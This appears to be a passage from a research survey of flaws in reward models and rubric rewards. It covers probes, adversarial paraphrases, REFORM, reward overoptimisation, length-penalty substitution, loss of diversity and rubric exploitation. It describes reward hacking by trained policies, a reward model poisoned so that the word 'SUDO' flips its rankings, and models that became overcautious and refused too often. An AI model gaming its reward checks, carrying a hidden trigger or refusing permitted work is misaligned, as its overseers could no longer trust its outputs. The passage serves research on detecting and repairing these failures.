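A successful probe doesn't show that the score depends on the quality. Suppose h contains two numbers, one for accuracy and one for tidiness, and w is (0, 1). A probe could recover accuracy perfectly from the first number, but the score would depend only on tidiness. A failed probe is more informative because the score is a weighted sum of h, so if no weighted sum predicts accuracy, the score can't either. Here the probes had only one pass through the training data, so some may have failed for lack of training.

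To test whether probe accuracy predicts the results of training, the researchers trained ten reward models on between 50,000 and 400,000 comparisons, then used each to train the same language model with PPO. For every quality, probe accuracy correlated above 0.8 with how often judges preferred the trained model's answers on that quality. But the ten reward models differed only in their base model and amount of training data. More data probably improved accuracy on all six qualities together, so the correlations don't show that improving a reward model's accuracy on correctness in particular makes a policy more correct.

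The internal state also helped identify doubtful scores. Huo and colleagues grouped labelled answers by their internal states and skipped any training sample that was far from every group. The resulting model won 62.5% of comparisons against the model before reward training, up from 57.3% with ordinary PPO. Skipping the same number of samples at random gave 54.3%.

### Scoring every one-word answer

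Probes and benchmarks cover only the qualities that researchers thought to test. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) avoided choosing test answers by having ten leading reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, and Gemma's has about 256,000.

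Two reward models from the same developer gave quite different rankings. One put "LOVE" at the top and words for violence, slurs and "Hitler" at the bottom. The other put "freedom" first and gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, including "homosexuals" in the second model. Christian and colleagues suspect that these words often occur in the rejected answers of harmlessness data, so the reward model learns to penalise the words themselves. That would be the same kind of mistake as rewarding "seek medical attention" whatever the symptoms.

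More common words also tended to score higher. Positive words are more common in English, which could explain this, but for some models the effect remained after the researchers controlled for how positive each word was. When the question asked for the worst thing ever, the effect remained in eight of the ten models.

The researchers then compared the models' rankings of more than 7,000 items with a human ranking based on 1.8 million votes from a website where visitors choose which of two items they rank higher. On average, a reward model and the human ranking put a pair of items in the same order about 65% of the time, while two reward models agreed about 78% of the time. People ranked "Black people" around 200th, whereas the models ranked the term 6,591st on average. The website's visitors don't represent the public, and they saw pictures that the models did not, so some disagreement between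 people and models is unsurprising. The disagreement between models is harder to explain, because they all had the same list and the same question.

Some of the qualities that a reward model scores highly seem to come from its base model rather than from the raters or their instructions. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* reports that reward models built on Llama favour words about agency and those built on Gemma favour words about communion, even when the preference data and training are identical.

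Exhaustive scoring works only for very short answers, because the number of possible answers multiplies with every added token. It can reveal that a reward model penalizes a particular word, but it can't test whether the score drops when a page of tax advice contains a subtle error.

### Edits that keep the meaning

With longer answers, researchers can change the wording, keep the content and check whether the ranking changes. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes such tests on four reward models, using only pairs that each model had ranked correctly. One method finds the five places in each answer where the score is most sensitive to the wording and has GPT-4o rewrite them without changing the meaning. It repeats this up to 15 times, stopping if the ranking flips. Another method adds a warning to the better answer, such as "This response may be harmful or misleading",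 and an endorsement to the worse one.

On Anthropic's harmlessness data, paraphrasing flipped 31–53% of the pairs, depending on the model, and the added phrases flipped 27–76%. On questions about common misconceptions, the ranges were 28–64% and 24–99%. Researchers had poisoned the training data of one of the four models for an earlier experiment. For that model, the word "SUDO" in the prompt flipped more than 90% of pairs on both datasets.

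These results come from a search for failures, so ordinary rewording would flip far fewer pairs. The paraphrase results also depend on GPT-4o having preserved the meaning. The added phrases are more debatable, because a reader might reasonably trust an answer less if it ends with a warning that it could be misleading. Still, a policy could add an endorsement to any answer, good or bad.

Before any edits, three of the four models ranked the truthful answer first in fewer than 30% of the misconception pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. These results may overstate the models' inaccuracy, because a program labeled the answers by comparing their wording with a reference answer. It could have marked a true answer as false because the wording differed.

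*Preference Instability in Reward Models* also tests repairs that leave the reward model's weights unchanged. A sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the model's internal state as thousands of features with few active at a time, makes the edited answers easier to recognise. A small added layer then corrects the score based on which features are active. For one Skywork model on the harmlessness data, this restored the right ranking in 81% of the pairs flipped by added phrases and 21% of those flipped by paraphrases. The 81% fell to 69% for added phrases that the correction had not been trained on. The next section covers a proof that no fixed test set can certify such a repair.

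### Searching for answers the model scores wrongly

The paraphrasing method starts from existing answers. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, write new ones, using the reward model to guide the search. Their method, REFORM, has four main steps:

1. Take a language model trained to give the kind of answer that raters preferred. At each word, consider its five most likely continuations and choose one that gives a low reward, with an adjustment to keep the text fluent. This should produce good answers with low scores.
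2. Do the reverse with a language model trained on flipped preferences, choosing continuations that give a high reward. This should produce bad answers with high scores.
3. Keep a supposedly good answer only if it scores below the original rejected answer, and a supposedly bad one only if it scores above the original preferred answer.
4. Add the new pairs to the training data with the intended labels and train the reward model again from scratch.

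To save computing, they generate variants for only the 5% of training pairs that the reward model already fits best. They choose these pairs because earlier work suggests that such pairs have the most influence.

The researchers tried this with Mistral 7B on two datasets about helpfulness and harm, which contained 42,537 and 75,077 training pairs. They then changed the test answers by making them longer or by repeating, misspelling or fully capitalizing harmful words. On average, the retrained reward models lost less accuracy under these changes than the originals did. Accuracy on unchanged pairs fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so these drops amount to about three and nine more mistakes, which could be chance. Fine-tuning the existing reward model on the new pairs alone, instead of retraining from scratch,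 cut its accuracy on the second dataset to 51.5%, barely better than guessing.

REFORM's search can find answers with low scores, but a low score is a mistake only if the answer is good. The reward model can't be used to check this, because it has already scored the answer as bad. REFORM instead assumes that a language model trained on preferred answers will keep producing good ones even when the search pushes it towards low scores. Pathmanathan and Huang checked this assumption by having Google's Gemini rate how harmful the new answers were, and they suggest collecting human judgements as a further safeguard.

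An example from the REFORM paper shows why this check matters. A user asks what to put in someone's shampoo bottle as a prank. The dataset's rejected answer, which suggests dirt, cat litter and crushed vitamins that might cause an allergic reaction, scores 0.73. REFORM generated a rambling, misspelled refusal that scored −3.56, and treated the low score as an error. The refusal is certainly less harmful, but raters had preferred an answer that suggested glitter and confetti, so it's far from clear that they would have wanted a garbled refusal to a harmless question. Retraining on that pair teaches the reward model to favor refusing, whether or not raters would agree.

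If raters missed a quality, the outside verdict has to come from someone who can recognize it. Suppose raters chose between tax answers by polish. A language model trained on their choices would write polished answers, some with the wrong deadline. REFORM would class all of these answers as good, so if the reward model gave a low score to one with a wrong deadline, REFORM would count that score as an error to correct. Gemini's ratings of harm wouldn't catch the wrong deadline either, unless Gemini was asked to check it and could identify the correct date.

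## Training experiments: what happens to a quality the learned reward ignores

To find out what happens to a neglected quality, researchers train a policy against a learned reward and measure its answers before and after.

### Rising scores, falling quality

In the classic demonstration, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained proxy reward models on the gold model's choices, then optimised against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. These curves changed smoothly with the proxy's size, so the researchers could predict the gold score's peak.

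Later work found the same rise and fall with direct preference optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the effect of the amount of data. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed from the reference policy, the best achievable gain in gold score is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

Their theory treats optimisation as picking the best of many answers whose values are independent draws from a normal distribution. The best of n draws is on average about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, and M comparisons can cover at most 2M answers. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, much smaller proxies and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97–99% of the variation in the gains. It implies that going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling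 on gains by only about 41%, because log M doubles and the ceiling grows with its square root. Letting K grow faster than log M risks overoptimisation.

Both studies treat the gold model's single score as the true measure of quality. A drop in that score doesn't show which quality got worse, and a quality that the gold model doesn't measure can't affect the score.

### A length penalty that cost accuracy

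Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, measured several qualities separately. They studied a common repair for reward models that overvalue length, which is to subtract points for every token:

reward = reward model's score − λ · (number of tokens / 100)

The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model with 3 billion parameters, against the publicly available reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt (four here) and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran each setting with four random seeds, for twelve runs of 600 steps each.

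They then tested the models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions and 1,000 trivia questions. For each trivia question, each model gave an answer in its own words and the probability that the answer was right. An AI judge compared the answers with the answer key.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
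| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

Training with the strongest penalty produced answers 17% shorter than training without one. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed about the same, which suggests the model hadn't become less capable in general. But trivia accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, and the model became slightly more confident. Without the penalty, both stayed about the same as before training, so the penalty caused the change.

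Lamparth and colleagues argue that the pressure moved from length to confidence. Earlier work had found that reward models score an otherwise identical answer higher when it sounds more confident. Hedges also add length, so a length penalty further favours dropping them. This fits the covariance result from the theory section, where a length penalty weakens the pressure towards any quality that tends to come with longer answers.

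Training pressure could also have shifted to other features that the reward model favors. Lamparth and colleagues cite a separate audit that tested 17 features on the same reward model and found ten that raised the score even though an AI judge disfavored them. These included triple spaces between words, invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official.

The evidence that accuracy fell is stronger than the evidence about whether the pressure shifted toward confidence. The gap between stated confidence and trivia accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, but 15 of those 19 points came from lower accuracy and four from higher confidence. The researchers didn't directly test whether the score depended more on confidence after the penalty. They also didn't count refusals to answer, which could lower accuracy without adding confident mistakes. The size of the drop is also uncertain.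 At λ = 8 the 95% confidence interval for trivia accuracy runs from 29% to 52%, and at λ = 4 the drop could be due to chance.

A length penalty might also increase sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit users whom the forum had judged to be at fault. Replies that endorsed the user were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for differences between models and posts. In the training runs, though, the share of correct answers that the model abandoned when a user objected showed no clear trend as λ rose (58%, 65% and 60%).

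### Telling a repair from a shifted problem

When a repair targets one spurious feature, Lamparth and colleagues classify it by checking how the trained policy has changed in true reward and in any other spurious feature.

| True reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful repair | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
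| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They class the λ = 8 runs as harmful substitution, treating trivia accuracy as the true reward and stated confidence as the other spurious feature. Another category covers repairs whose outcome depends on which answers the developer used to estimate the bias.

Their main theorem is that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish between successful repair, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the developer knows the true reward of every test answer. The proof constructs four situations in which the test answers, their scores and their true rewards are identical, so any benchmark gives the same result in all four. Only the reference policies differ, but the trained policies fall into four different categories.

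A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose users care only about accuracy, and a reward model ignores accuracy but gives one point per unit of length and one per unit of confidence. The developer removes the points for length. If all three qualities are normally distributed among the reference policy's answers with a standard deviation of 1, and β is 1, the repair changes the average of accuracy or confidence by minus its correlation with length. Four reference policies then give four outcomes:

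| Correlation of length with accuracy | Correlation of length with confidence | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | Successful repair |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| +0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | Overcorrection |

A benchmark's answers come from other sources and have their own correlations, which stay the same whichever policy the developer trains. The argument wouldn't apply to a test set sampled from the reference policy itself, but standard benchmarks aren't built that way, and such a sample can miss the rare answers that strong training favours.

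Benchmarks that check only rankings also miss changes in the scale of the scores. Halving every score leaves all the rankings unchanged, but the policy then trains as if β had doubled. A correction for length usually changes the spread of the scores, so it can accidentally make training stronger or weaker.

A developer can identify the outcome by training one policy on the original reward and another on the repaired reward, then comparing the two policies' true reward and other spurious features. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this comparison is enough, although the proof is short because those measurements define the categories. In practice, they recommend best-of-N sampling or a short training run with at least two reference policies, and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

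Even this check covers only the features someone measures. A developer who looked only at length and multiple-choice accuracy would have judged the λ = 8 runs successful. Someone also has to measure the true reward, which is hardest for the qualities raters miss.

### Thirty published repairs

Lamparth and colleagues re-tested two published corrections for length on five reward models. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers and used the reward model to select one. The first correction fits a curve of score against length and subtracts it from the score. With all prompts pooled, it reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04.

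But best-of-N sampling only compares answers to the same prompt. The average strength of the correlation was slightly higher within prompts (0.12) than in the pooled data (0.10). One reward model mildly favored longer answers in the pooled data (0.07) but more strongly favored shorter ones within prompts (−0.14). The two figures can differ because a pooled correlation partly reflects differences between questions, some of which need an essay and others only a date.

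The effects on the chosen answers were small. In a length-adjusted comparison, the corrected reward models' choices won between 48.2% and 51.2% of the time, significantly more than half for two models and significantly less for two others. The second correction, from earlier work by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal state. It improved the choices of four reward models but worsened those of the fifth, whose choices won only 46.2% of the time.

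The team also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training. None reported the evidence needed to confirm a successful repair:

- Five showed true reward falling in at least one setting, although for two of them the evidence came from the re-test.
- Twelve reported better results from the trained policy but didn't track enough other features to rule out substitution.
- Thirteen didn't measure the repair's effect on true reward, or didn't separate it from the effects of other changes.

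In one of the failures, researchers balanced the preference data to stop longer answers from winning more often. The policy's answers shrank from 198 tokens before reward training to 125 after it. An AI judge preferred them in 25% of comparisons and rejected them in 45%.

A repair may have worked even where evidence is missing. In one of the twelve works, both human raters and AI judges preferred the corrected policy, and its answers were shorter.

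The theorem applies to models of any size, but it doesn't show how often a repair merely shifts the problem. The paper's one full demonstration used a single small model, one reward model and one set of prompts. The runs were short, updated only a small set of added weights and limited answers to 256 tokens. Lamparth and colleagues cite a similar experiment on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, in which quality declined late in training despite a length penalty. The models had become overcautious and refused too often, but nobody compared their refusals with those from a run without the penalty. Developers therefore have good reason to test for substitution, but there isn't enough evidence to call it the usual result.

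### Variety across answers

A reward that scores one answer at a time can't measure variety, as in the example of the thirty pupils' drafts.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar language models' answers to open-ended requests are. They took 100 requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers to each request from each of more than 70 models, 25 of which they report in detail. They converted each answer into a list of numbers called an embedding and calculated the cosine similarity between embeddings, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.

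Answers to the same request from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave identical mottos when asked for one for a social media page about success, wealth and self-help.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these figures are less dramatic than they sound. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, about 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70–0.72, and 20–32% of them exceeded 0.8. Same-request pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often,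 so some excess similarity remains, but much less than the first comparison suggested.

Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the study's best-known example, metaphors about time. One metaphor dominated even more than Jiang and colleagues had implied when they wrongly described two clusters of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In the original data available to Schaeffer and colleagues, 90% of answers used a river and 3% used weaving. In their new sample from 15 models, most of them more recent, 80.5% used a river. Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

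Neither study compared the models with people, who have long likened time to a river and might do so just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of them. Both studies tested finished models, so they can't show which stage of training made the answers similar.

### Which stage of training reduces variety

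In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared the training stages of Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model whose developers had released a copy after each stage. They asked each copy to continue poems and measured diversity as 100% minus the average similarity between answers. Diversity was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after fine-tuning on example answers and 10.8% after direct preference optimisation. Preference training roughly halved the diversity that remained after fine-tuning, but fine-tuning had removed more.

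Fine-tuning on examples doesn't always have this effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models start out too varied and others too uniform, and that fine-tuning can move both towards the target. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an extreme case of uniformity. When prompts called for an even spread of answers over several options, the models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. The paper attributes this to training models to follow instructions.

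Less variety can be an improvement. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, a 2025 conference paper on book reviews and code, found that less varied code was sometimes more efficient, but it also warns that models may fail to share a range of opinions.

### Raters' taste for the typical

If the reward depended only on how useful an answer is, equally useful answers would keep the odds they had in the reference policy. Zhang and colleagues argue that raters break such ties in favour of familiar text. They write the reward, apart from noise, as

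r(x, y) = u(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x)

Here u is the answer's usefulness, and the second term measures how typical the answer is by its probability under the reference policy. Substituting this into the formula for the optimal policy gives

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(u(x, y) / β)

Suppose a model tells one joke three times as often as another that is equally funny. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 3, and training raises the ratio from 3:1 to 27:1. Each joke is as good as before, but users hear the second one much less often.

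Zhang and colleagues tested for this bias on 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. Answers that were more probable under a base model tended to get higher helpfulness ratings. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero.

Equally correct answers may differ in clarity or completeness, so α could partly reflect real differences in quality. The estimates also can't be inserted directly into the formula, because they use the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. They support the claim that raters lean towards typical text, but they don't show how much this reduces variety. If the bias is real, a perfectly fitted reward model would preserve it, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes that more preference data wouldn't remove it.

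A reward model can also reduce variety by giving different scores to equally good answers, because training magnifies small differences in score. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and found that reward model scores correlated less strongly with the average human ratings among answers of similar quality. Some of that drop was inevitable, since correlations tend to weaken when the ratings vary less.

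### Getting variety back

Much of the variety remains in the model, and the right prompt can recover some of it. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues ask a model for five answers with a probability for each. With this prompt, the preference-trained version of Tulu kept about two-thirds of the base model's diversity in poems, compared with about a quarter for an ordinary request.

People also noticed a difference when they rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

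| | Ordinary request | Request for several answers | Several answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for several at once. For poems and stories, asking for probabilities helped more.

Schaeffer and colleagues tried rewording the request for a metaphor, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that an AI judge could classify. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* found that simple changes to prompts or sampling weren't enough to restore variety in book reviews and code. Prompts also leave the reward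 unchanged, so someone has to know that variety is missing and ask for it, although a company could add such instructions without users seeing them.

The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes three attempts to build variety into preference training. DivPO selects training answers that are good and rare, a method by Chung and colleagues gives unusual answers more weight in the training objective, and CRPO rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness. The first two depend on how an answer compares with other answers to the same prompt, information that an ordinary reward model does not receive. In the classroom example, a good draft with an unusual argument would count for more than an equally good draft with the common argument.

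These comparisons cover only the answers in one model's training data, so they don't directly make different companies' assistants less alike. Rarity is also only a proxy for useful variety, because false or irrelevant arguments can be rare. Like a length penalty, a reward for rarity needs to be checked by training with and without it to see whether accuracy or any other quality changes.

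## Training experiments with written checklists as the reward

You can tell whether a written rubric includes accuracy by reading it, but finding out whether a learned reward model ignores accuracy takes experiments. Most of the evidence on training with rubrics comes from models with 4 to 8 billion parameters answering medical and science questions, and AI judges usually decide which answers are better.

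### From a checklist to a score

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and science questions. The models worked from a reference answer and typically wrote seven or eight criteria per question. They labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. During training, the verifier (GPT-4o-mini) checks an answer against each criterion, and the reward is

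r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. An answer meets a pitfall criterion by avoiding the pitfall.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The table applies the rubric to two answers invented for illustration. The short one gives the safe dose and the reason for it, while the detailed one recommends all 780 milliequivalents at once but mentions the risk.

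| Criterion | Weight | Short, safe answer | Detailed, dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Shows the calculation, then the lower dose | 0.7 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Notes how severe the condition is | 0.3 | No | Yes |
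| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 49% | 55% |

The answer with the fivefold overdose gets the higher reward, even though the rubric names the safe dose and calls it essential.

Gunjal and colleagues also had the verifier read the whole rubric and give the answer one score from 1 to 10, which worked best overall. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians, a model trained this way scored up to 31% higher than one trained on a judge's overall rating without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, the gain was up to 7%.

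Part of the benefit came from the reference answers. In a smaller experiment, training on a judge's overall rating gave a HealthBench score of 23.9%. Showing that judge the reference answer raised the score to 31.7%, and turning the reference answer into a rubric raised it to 35.9%. Rubrics written without a reference answer gave 32.0%.

The HealthBench score was 37.2% with or without the pitfall criteria. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a language model has difficulty writing useful pitfall criteria because it would have to predict the mistakes that the trained model will make.

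In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared checklists with learned reward models. They took 130,000 instructions from real users and generated answers of varying quality. A large model then listed the ways an answer could fail, as weighted yes-or-no questions. The same model graded two new answers on every item, and a program helped with items such as counting letters. The answer with the higher weighted average became the preferred one for direct preference optimisation.

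Training on these pairs improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all five benchmarks, while training with either of two leading reward models improved some results and worsened others. On InFoBench, which tests whether answers meet detailed requirements, the score rose from 78.1 to 84.1 with checklists, and to 82.0 and 83.5 with the two reward models. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, one of the reward models did much better than the checklists. Three of the five benchmarks test explicit constraints, which favours a method that trains on lists of such constraints.

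In their first runs, Viswanathan and colleagues found that the model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer, so they added to every checklist a criterion requiring a direct answer without excess material.

### Credit for things the answer doesn't contain

A rubric reward can go wrong because the verifier misapplies the rubric or because the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two failures in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models from different companies then graded the same answers by the same rubrics, so any gap between the verifier's score and the panel's comes from the verifier. Before training, the weak verifier agreed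 with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong one agreed on 92% of both.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the verifier had newly credited since the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these, weighted by importance, that all three panel models judged unmet. With the weak verifier, the rate rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions. These figures are conservative, since a criterion was not counted if even one panel model judged it met.

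On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although its training reward kept rising. The model trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36% of cases, the verifier gave credit for meeting only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 35%, it treated something implied or missing as if the answer stated it, and in 29% it accepted something related but different. The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions.

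They also propose a warning sign that needs no panel. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much less probable those answers become when they remove the rubric. This gap followed the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and stopped shrinking around when that score peaked. But the panel used the same rubric, so the warning sign may not reveal damage to a quality that the rubric omits.

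In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested verifiers on 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion, after GPT-5.5 had removed everything that met it. GPT-4o-mini still gave the credit in 82% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 70%. In one example, a heart patient asks how often to have check-ups and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The answer only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the verifier marks the criterion as met.

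In their fix, the verifier scores each criterion three times, for whether the answer satisfies it, whether the answer contains the required information or action, and whether evidence supports it. The lowest score is the one used. Between stages of training, the method gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the policy keeps failing. It also rewords loose criteria, for example by replacing "considers the patient's location" with "asks for the patient's location".

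With Qwen3-4B, accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical abstracts, rose from 72.4% with an ordinary rubric reward to 78.4% with the repair. The score on the hardest part of HealthBench rose from 10.6 to 13.0. Using a variant of the optimisation algorithm instead of the repair gave 76.6% on PubMedQA and 13.3 on HealthBench, so the repair's advantage is small or absent against a better baseline. Fan and Yoon ran each configuration only once.

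MetaRubric can't add a missing quality to a rubric, because it accepts a rewording only if the original requirement stays the same. Its reward does include general scores for relevance, coherence, concision and supported claims, but the researchers chose those qualities in advance.

### What judges prefer when they can't see the rubric

To find gaps in the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the model's answers from before and after it was trained with the strong verifier. With the medical rubrics, the panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%.

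They also rated five qualities on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The strong verifier reduced the damage but did not prevent it. The damage was smallest on science questions with that verifier, where the trained model still won only 37.6% of comparisons on overall quality.

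Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the remaining damage to what the rubrics list. They classified 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts and found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Only 8.6% went to criteria that reward verified correctness or the absence of something undesirable. Over training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and absence criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers also grew longer and contained more false claims.

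The imbalance is hard to avoid because a rubric writer can list the facts an answer about chest pain should include, but not every way it could mislead. Even HealthBench's physicians put 76% of the weight on presence criteria.

The evidence for this explanation is correlational, because the researchers didn't change the rubrics and train again. They also trained only once per configuration, and the judges that preferred the untrained model were language models too.

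### Missing criteria or adding up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal but attributes it to the weighted sum. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the criteria written for each individual question. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and the researchers kept out of training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. An AI judge scored both and agreed with physicians nearly as well as they agreed with one another.

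Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The researchers repeated the training to track its progress, and most of the fall came in the first 50 of 300 steps. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in text.

The paper starts from the fact that a weighted sum gives each criterion a fixed number of points, however hard it is to meet. Deciding correctly whether a patient needs an ambulance may earn the same as a reminder to drink water. Training favours reminders because the policy can always add one, but can't reliably make the right decision about the ambulance. The detailed answer about bicarbonate made up for its overdose in the same way, with points from other criteria.

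The researchers checked this incentive before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, and recommending a needless high-risk test changed it by 0.3. Merely rewording an answer changed the reward by about one point.

Their repair, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical decision. A group counts only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

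r = Σ Wₖsₖ / Σ Wₖ

Here Wₖ is the total weight of the criteria in group k, and sₖ is 1 if the answer meets all of them and 0 otherwise. Suppose the bicarbonate criteria form one group about the dose and its risks and another about the calculation. The safe answer still gets 49% because it meets all the criteria in the first group, while the dangerous answer completes neither group and gets 0%.

A language model rewrites each group of criteria as a short description ending with a failure clause, which names a fault that voids the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. These clauses can penalise faults that the original criteria did not cover. With ProRubric, adding the needless test lowers the reward by 5.8 points.

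The researchers then trained models with several versions of the reward. "Original criteria" in the table means that the wording stayed exactly the same.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Original criteria, weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same, with the length limit halved | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same, with more weight on critical criteria | 32.0 | 25.3 |
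| Original criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Original criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric without explicit failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 |

Changing only how the criteria were combined recovered 9 to 11 of the 28 points lost, and the results held across three training runs for each reward. This shows that the weighted sum caused part of the loss, and it is stronger evidence than a correlation would be. Shorter answers and different weights hardly helped.

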